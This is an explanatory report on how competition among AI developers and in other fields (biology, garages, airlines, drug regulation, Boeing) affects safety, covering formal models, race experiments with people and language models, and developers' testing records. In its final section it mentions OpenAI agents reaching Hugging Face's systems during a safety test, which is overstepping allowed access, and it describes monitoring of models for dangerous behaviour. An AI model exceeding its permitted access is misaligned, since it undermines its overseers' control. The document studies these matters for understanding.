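| **Each firm counts all the hazard it creates, but the prize still rewards speed** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **The prize no longer rewards speed, but firms still ignore their rivals' losses** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
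| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had chosen them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing firms use half their computing power for capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that the firms would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be for firms to race this fast, not that rivalry makes them do so. At the fitted strength, a one-year head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as strong, the firms would devote 8 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would devote as much as they could,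 and the chance would be 81 percent.

The split between the two causes also depends on the order in which Gan removes them and on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving from the race to the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of that reduction if Gan does it first, but only 39 percent if Gan does it after making firms count all the hazard they create. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A firm that ignores its rivals' losses gives three times the weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share over both orders falls from 65 to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, no contest would be strong enough to make the firms choose the assumed speed. Surveys of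 AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the futures these researchers had in mind.

One firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the cautious firm's own slowdown, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not reacted. If the prize were worth less compared with what every firm keeps anyway, a small slowdown could even make rivals speed up.

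Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, but this follows from the model's design. Firms set their research share only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish such a rival, and the same pledge could last in the middle range of risk.

In Gan's model, safety requirements without a speed limit only partly reduce the chance of catastrophe. If every firm must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing firms increase their capability research to the remaining 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the firms as much as the common rule, because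 no firm could get ahead. But real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make firms wait. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can release a product now or test it first and decide later. Releasing the product shows whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If the two products are alike, a firm can learn about the safety of its own from its rival's release.

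Suppose both products are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent. The whole market for a safe product is worth 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe product costs its makers 100 in total. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected profits per firm:

| | Testing finds 75% of unsafe products; an early firm keeps 60% of the market | Testing finds every unsafe product; an early firm keeps 90% of the market |
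|---|---|---|
| **Both release now** | 10 | 10 |
| **This firm releases now, its rival waits** | 4 | 16 |
| **This firm waits, its rival releases now** | 16 | 4 |
| **Both test first** | 7 | 20 |

With weaker testing and a small early advantage, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore wait and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both released now. With perfect testing and a large early advantage, each would earn 20 if both tested first. But a firm that expects its rival to release now will also release now, because it would earn 10 that way and 4 by testing first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

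They call the waiting in the left-hand column "insufficient entry", meaning too little entry to maximize the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, everyone else is better off with the delay, which competition has helped to produce. The result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. This is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less so for a model that has copied itself elsewhere or whose files anyone can download.

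### Competition among business customers

Most companies that use AI buy it from a developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The agencies' chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer does some safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then add safety training of their own.

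An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. It therefore gains more from safety than the agencies do as a group, and it invests more than would maximise the industry's profits. Suppose five agencies score 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 (unrelated services) to 1 (identical services), and doubling the training data halves the accident rate. If the agencies do the final part of the training themselves, each chatbot gets about 1.9 times as much safety training as the group would choose. More competition doesn't always improve safety, because it also reduces profits and leaves each agency with less to gain from further training. When there are few agencies, adding one can reduce the total safety training behind each chatbot.

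The developer's incentives are weaker. Its safety work helps every agency, so it invests more when it has more customers. But it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees, and may do less of this work than the agencies would together be willing to pay for. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it also invests less as the agencies' services become more alike, because their competition reduces what it can earn. It invests more if it charges a fixed subscription.

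Tsoy studies ordinary errors, such as offensive replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The main version of the model has only one developer, so there is no race at the frontier. Competition among customers can therefore improve everyday reliability even while competition among developers makes the largest risks worse.

### What would have to be measured

Researchers could obtain some of the missing numbers. They could estimate *a* and *b* in Fudenberg and Koh's profit function from changes in developers' revenue after their own releases and their rivals', if they could separate those changes from general growth in demand. To test Choi and colleagues' model, they could give several companies' AI models the same safety tests and see whether the models fail together. They could also compare the faults that developers find before release with those that appear afterwards.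 Testing Tsoy's model would require records of whether business customers change supplier after a safety failure.

The strength of the contest is harder to measure. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, but that is only one case, and it is weak evidence about a market in which AI systems build their own successors. Researchers would need to follow many leads over several years, and an error of a factor of two is enough to move Gan's result from 75 percent to 49 or 81 percent.

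The hazard and *g* are the hardest quantities to measure. No catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and there is no common scale for safety knowledge and capability, so nobody can say whether the frontier is above the threshold, or by how much.

A slowdown by a leading developer would provide more direct evidence, if observers interpreted it correctly. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until it has caught up. A rival that hurries while the leader waits is therefore consistent with both models, and observers would learn more from how the two behave once they are level.

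## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The developers in these models calculate their best choice or copy whichever rival is doing well, but real people may do neither. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play a two-player version of Han's SAFE and UNSAFE game, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

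### A race for two pounds

The volunteers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the software paired them at random. Each player represented a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

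Only a winner could be punished for unsafe moves. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner faced that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which he or she had played Unsafe, and a setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. For players who make the same choice in all nine rounds, these rules give the following expected earnings in points:

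| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, both do much better if both play Safe. But players can also mix their moves. A player whose rival always plays Safe can win by half a step with one Unsafe move. Over nine rounds, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90, and the player can then expect about 99 points instead of 59. A little unsafe play is therefore tempting at every level of risk, which may help explain the results.

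### The predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's taste for risk to influence the choice. Neither prediction held in their main analysis, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by having them pick one of six gambles, did not predict how they played.

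The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and for paired players' effects on each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

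A copying model of the kind Han and colleagues used fits these results poorly. If players strongly favour the most successful strategy, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, but real players barely changed their behaviour as the risk rose. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players only loosely favour successful strategies and sometimes switch at random. The sharp thresholds in such models are therefore a poor guide to how people will behave on either side of them.

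### Copying a rival's unsafe move

After these failures, the researchers searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed regression, among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (e to the power of the coefficient, 0.607). If such a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, they would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

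The effect is smaller in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient is 0.282, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). This regression may understate the effect, because the software paired strangers at random. Some of what a pair has in common therefore probably comes from the players' earlier reactions to each other, and the baseline removes it from the estimate. Copying is still the experiment's best-supported finding, though it needs a repeat in which researchers predict it beforehand.

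### Does falling behind make players reckless?

The paper's title refers to a weaker finding. In the most detailed regression, each step a player is ahead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That holds only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and fewer than half of all rounds can have been like that. If a player's own last move was Unsafe, the combined coefficients make leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The main effect also loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's opening move. In simpler regressions, which assume that a lead has the same effect whatever the players did last, the coefficient is positive.

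*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. This does not refute the finding, because unsafe moves put players ahead, but it does show how hard it is to separate the effect of a player's position from the choices that led to it. An experimenter could separate them by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

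Under the game's rules, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe at no risk and earn more in each round. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe for this reason, more than from fear of falling behind. A real company that is behind has no such protection if its product causes an accident.

### What the race left out

Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show whether competition made people take more risks than they would have taken alone. Older experiments on tournaments come closer, because researchers varied the contest itself. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take more risks when doing so improves their standing against others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the players' sex and whether they won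 or lost earlier contests. These results make it more plausible that falling behind encourages recklessness, but few of those experiments involved a repeated race in which risky moves both bring a player closer to the finish and build up danger.

In the 2026 race, a setback also harmed only the winner, who lost a little over £2, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a danger they share with others. Some players would probably take more care if strangers could be harmed, and others might take less.

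The players also had no board, investors, laws or reputation to consider. The experiment is useful evidence of how people respond to one another when they know the rules and the odds, but the 56 percent rate of Unsafe play is not an estimate of how often a developer would cut corners on safety.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano chose it 54 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time over the same rounds, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

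The models also differed in how they responded to the level of risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices, with people's choices counted from the second round:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
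| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, changed its behavior most between risk levels, making Unsafe moves almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

GPT-5.4 nano played much like people on average, but its rival's last move was far less useful for predicting its next one. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it played Unsafe far less often than they did. People's play also varied more. The researchers sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns and found people in all of them, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

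Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Safety did not decline steadily as players were added, although several formal models predict that it would. This is only weak evidence against those models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

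Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers varied how the prompt described the company's executive, using six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent whatever their own taste for risk. An operator who let such a model make competitive decisions could largely determine how much risk it took by how the prompt described the company.

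The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected earnings correctly only 17 percent. Its share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. Pham and colleagues did not give the comprehension test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may do better. Those models may also have reacted more to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" than to the payoffs.

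### Role-playing the race between companies and governments

More detailed games include some of what the two-player race leaves out, but researchers have less control over them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort among AI projects, including safety work. They can keep their moves secret. A roll of the dice usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

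When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, yet those closest to the most advanced AI tended to leave their own safety work until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When the parties reached one, the facilitator could ask each in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, these teams often had no time left to respond to a broken promise.

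No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams paused before they had built such a system, and those games often ended better.

How far this applies to real developers depends partly on who played. In at least ten games most of the players worked in AI development or governance, but AI companies arranged only four games, and 19 were for courses or student groups. The evidence is also informal, because the three facilitators wrote the study from their own recollections and had completed record forms for only 17 games. They had also ruled on the players' moves and designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the fact that companies raced is partly an assumption of the game.

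The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed delay and many players already worried about AI risk. But an average session lasted less than five hours, and a team that waited at the end gave up its chance of winning and had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. The games are therefore a better guide to the last months of a race than to the AI market of 2026.

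## What competition did to safety and quality in other fields

Economists have measured how rivalry, low profits or deadlines affected the quality of work by scientists, garages, airlines and drug regulators, who all have more at stake than the volunteers who raced for two pounds. How far each result applies to AI depends on how closely the field studied resembles AI development.

### Protein structures

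*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, dates each structure and scores how well it fits the experimental data. Being first matters to these scientists, though less than one might expect. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured how much a team loses by finishing second. The second team is nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper receives 21 percent fewer citations (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

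Promising proteins attract more teams. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific promise from facts known beforehand, such as the organism it comes from and how many earlier papers covered it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. In university and company laboratories, about 10 percent of the promising proteins ended in a race between teams, compared with 6 percent of the less promising ones. The laboratories turned their data on a promising protein into a finished structure about two and a half months faster, a job that otherwise took about 22 months. The structures of promising proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

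Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Controlling for their size and complexity shrinks the quality gap by only a tenth, but such controls can miss much of what makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore compared the laboratories with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they gain little from being first. Quality also fell with promise in these groups, but the regression coefficients imply a drop of about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the laboratories. The difference of about 0.4, a little over half of the original gap, would be attributable to competition. The public groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the laboratories worked faster on them. This comparison assumes that promise is equally related to difficulty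 in both samples, which is uncertain because the public groups worked on smaller and simpler proteins.

Hill and Stein avoided that problem with a survey experiment. They randomly varied how much competition researchers in several sciences believed a project faced, and those who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from what researchers do in the laboratory, but these results are consistent with the evidence from the archive.

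Other teams later improved most of the poor structures, so the lasting cost was the repeated work. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure.

AI developers also work in secret, value being first and do checks that outsiders can't easily observe. They have no equivalent of the archive's agreed scores, which should make it easier to skip a check unnoticed. The largest difference is that an AI release could cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo, whereas researchers can redo a poor protein structure later.

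### Garages that test their customers' cars

Some customers want a lower standard. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle-emissions tests by 11,423 private facilities, most of them garages, in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, even when a car pollutes and the people who breathe the air would prefer it to fail. A garage that keeps its customers happy can earn thousands of dollars a year from them in servicing and repairs.

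Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor up to the sixth made garages more lenient, though by less each time. New garages, which had few customers, responded most strongly to competition, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded least.

Bennett and colleagues used a change in the test to check whether drivers in competitive areas owned cleaner cars. From 2004, the state tested cars of model year 1996 or later through their onboard computers, while older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can fake by testing a different car. Competition increased leniency significantly more where results were easiest to manipulate, and a difference in the cars would not easily explain that. Tighter standards may not help much. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion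 and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The garages are most comparable to the people who check AI developers' work. If developers can choose their outside auditors under the White House accord and replace them after a bad report, the auditors will be in the same position as the garages. There is a similar risk with credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to judge their bonds. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. AI auditors could be even more lenient than garages, because frontier models have no agreed pass mark. But they would also have far fewer clients, and an auditor could lose all of them after one scandal.

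### Airlines' profits and accidents

Lack of money can also make companies less careful. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents in the following year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own average over the years. It is therefore unlikely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

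The same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents at the smallest airlines in the sample, but made no clear difference at the largest. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines find it easier to raise money, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, watches them more closely.

Low profit is different from competition. Airlines competed much more freely after the American government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and Rose's data show no increase in accident risk. The safety rules remained in force, so the data can't show what competition would have done without them.

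Later research found a more complicated link between profit and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target.

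Frontier developers resemble Rose's largest airlines in size and access to capital, but the small ones in how freely they can choose their level of safety, so it is hard to predict from these results how a bad financial year would affect their safety. The effect would also be hard to measure afterwards, because no one has an accident record for AI like the one for airlines, which make millions of comparable flights and can hardly conceal a crash.

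### Drug reviews before a deadline

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, has accepted fees from drug companies in return for promising quick decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe.

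The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter issued a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures show that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result considerably.

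Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. In their own regressions, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had answered the 2008 study as an FDA economist, so both sides had earlier positions to defend.

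Evidence from outside this dispute gives Carpenter some support. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied informal deadlines that don't bind regulators, such as the end of a month or the eve of a national holiday. They found that across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice an even share. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines had more reports of harm afterwards, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most rushed approvals. The pattern could partly reflect companies submitting different kinds of drug at different times of year, and a slower review can also harm patients who are waiting for a drug that works.

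These regulators had no competitors hurrying them, so the studies are evidence about haste rather than competition. AI developers also have launch dates, and some faults in a model, like some side effects of a drug, appear only after many people have used it. But the FDA can refuse a drug after years of clinical trials, while an AI company's testers work for the company that wants to launch the model.

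### Where competition goes with better quality

Other studies have found the opposite. Research summarised in *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that firms facing more competition tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Bennett and colleagues mention that car dealers and supermarkets keep more stock when they face more competition, though studies of factories and other retailers found the reverse.

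Competition may improve safety and quality only when customers notice the difference or the firm bears the cost of failing, which would explain most of these results. Shoppers notice empty shelves, and employers pay for injuries through lost work and compensation. But drivers gain nothing from a strict emissions test, and a journal's readers may not notice that a biologist skipped a check. If so, AI customers will also reward only the safety they notice. No study here tested this explanation across industries.

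### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of commercial pressure also comes from aviation. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading.

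The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in their final report, in September 2020, that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's 737 MAX programme under great financial pressure, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software. According to the report, Boeing did not tell the FAA that its own test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic.

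Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and maintenance failures as well as the design. Airbus faced the same rivalry and had no comparable pair of crashes. So competition may have been one cause, but it didn't make the crashes inevitable.

Boeing resembles a frontier developer. It had one main rival, knew far more about its product than its customers did, and sold to buyers who wanted to avoid a costly precaution. Its regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. After the second crash, authorities around the world could at least ground the aircraft, whereas no authority has an equally established way to recall an AI model.

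### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

States have raced against rivals that were further behind than they thought. The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely because refugee physicists feared that Germany would build one first. The German army had given up on a wartime bomb by 1942. American investigators learned from captured papers in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. A race can therefore continue after the original rival is gone, although the war with Japan still gave the government a reason to hurry, so the case does not show that the project would have continued in peacetime.

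The race to build the atomic bomb had a mixed effect on safety. Before the first test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. But the army gave no warning to people living near the test site, probably more because of secrecy than haste.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

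Governments that quote the American lead over China in months face a similar problem, because neither side can see all of the other's unreleased models, and the satellites that count missile silos can't measure what a model in a data centre can do. They do have more information than governments had in 1944, since companies in both countries sell their models and outsiders test them. These histories support the claim that fear can start a race on false information and that better information may come too late to stop it. They are weak evidence that racing lowers safety, because nobody can compare either programme with a slower version of itself.

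### Which findings apply best to AI

Hill and Stein found that when being first brings a reward, capable people finish sooner and check less. Of the results here, this one has the strongest case for applying to AI, because the study has a comparison group with less reason to race and an experiment that varied competition at random, and because much of AI development is research. But it suggests a moderate effect. The biologists did somewhat worse work on their most important projects, whereas in the harshest versions of Armstrong's model, close rivals abandon precautions altogether.

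The emissions study applies almost as well, though more to auditors than to developers. The evidence from airlines and drug reviews is less useful here because it concerns profit and deadlines, and later studies dispute or complicate both results. The Boeing case can't show how often companies hide dangerous faults while trying to catch up with a rival, but it shows that this can happen even when a company has a regulator, a long accident record and strong reasons to fear a crash.

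## How AI developers have tested, staffed and kept their promises

AI safety tests have no public archive like the one Hill and Stein used to measure haste among biologists. Developers decide which tests to run, how long to spend on them and what to publish. Most figures on how carefully developers test therefore come from the companies themselves or from employees and testers who talk to journalists, and outsiders can check very few of these figures.

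### Testing time

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and were later sometimes given less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), on Investing.com, says that testing had also become less thorough and that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. All three accounts rest on the same article, so they count as one piece of evidence.

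In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing faster. That is plausible for routine checks, but someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

Some outside testers made a similar complaint in July 2026, telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits its use, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. These accounts can't be combined with the Financial Times figures to show a longer trend, because the outside testers previously had weeks, not months, and the earlier report also covered OpenAI's own staff. By comparison, a White House framework described in Mint Research's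 *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) would give federal officials up to 30 days to review certain frontier models before wider release.

Nobody can verify these testing times, because developers don't have to publish when testers first got access. Testers could publish the date themselves, but Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company may say less than they know, and those who do speak may be the most dissatisfied.

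How long a developer waits before releasing a model is also a poorer measure of care than it was in 2023. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals can do harm during training or internal tests. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems did so during a safety test, and six more months of such tests before release might only have given them more opportunities.

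### Missing and late safety reports

Publication dates are easier to check. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short first card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and said the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August.

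These cases differ in seriousness. If GPT-4.1 was no more capable than models OpenAI had already tested, a new report would have added little. Google and xAI, however, were offering the public some of their most capable models, and by the time the model cards came out, readers could no longer influence the decision to release.

DeepSeek published a system card for its V3.2 model in December 2025, but the card doesn't mention any pre-release safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim says the company may have run tests without publishing the results. He also thinks V3.2 is probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he is concerned that DeepSeek lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Users can easily remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot take it back.

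DeepSeek, like any developer, may have run tests without publishing a report. But without a report, rivals have to guess, and a suspicious rival may assume there were no tests. Hashim expects DeepSeek's silence to help American companies that want to cut corners, because they can say that dangerous models will exist anyway.

### Computing power and staff

Safety research needs the same chips as the work that makes models more capable, so how a developer divides its computing power might show its priorities. Anthropic has given the clearest figure. Wang and Soni of Reuters report that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, and it does not disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety research. One week may not be typical, and the percentage leaves out the computing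 power that serves customers. If research took half of Anthropic's computing power, safety research would get 3 percent of the total, compared with the 5 percent that Gan assumed for the three racing firms.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. Over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI far more capable than people. It gave the work to a new team, Superalignment, which it disbanded less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. It was also unclear how to calculate the 20 percent. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2023, for instance, would be only 2 percent of a total ten times as large.

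OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a different 20 percent figure. It estimates the cost of the systems that watch OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour at roughly 20 percent of the inference they monitor. Inference is the computing needed to run a trained model, so the figure is not a share of all OpenAI's computing power. Altman has also said that OpenAI moved "a lot of compute" to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, but he gave no amount in the remarks that Mowshowitz quotes.

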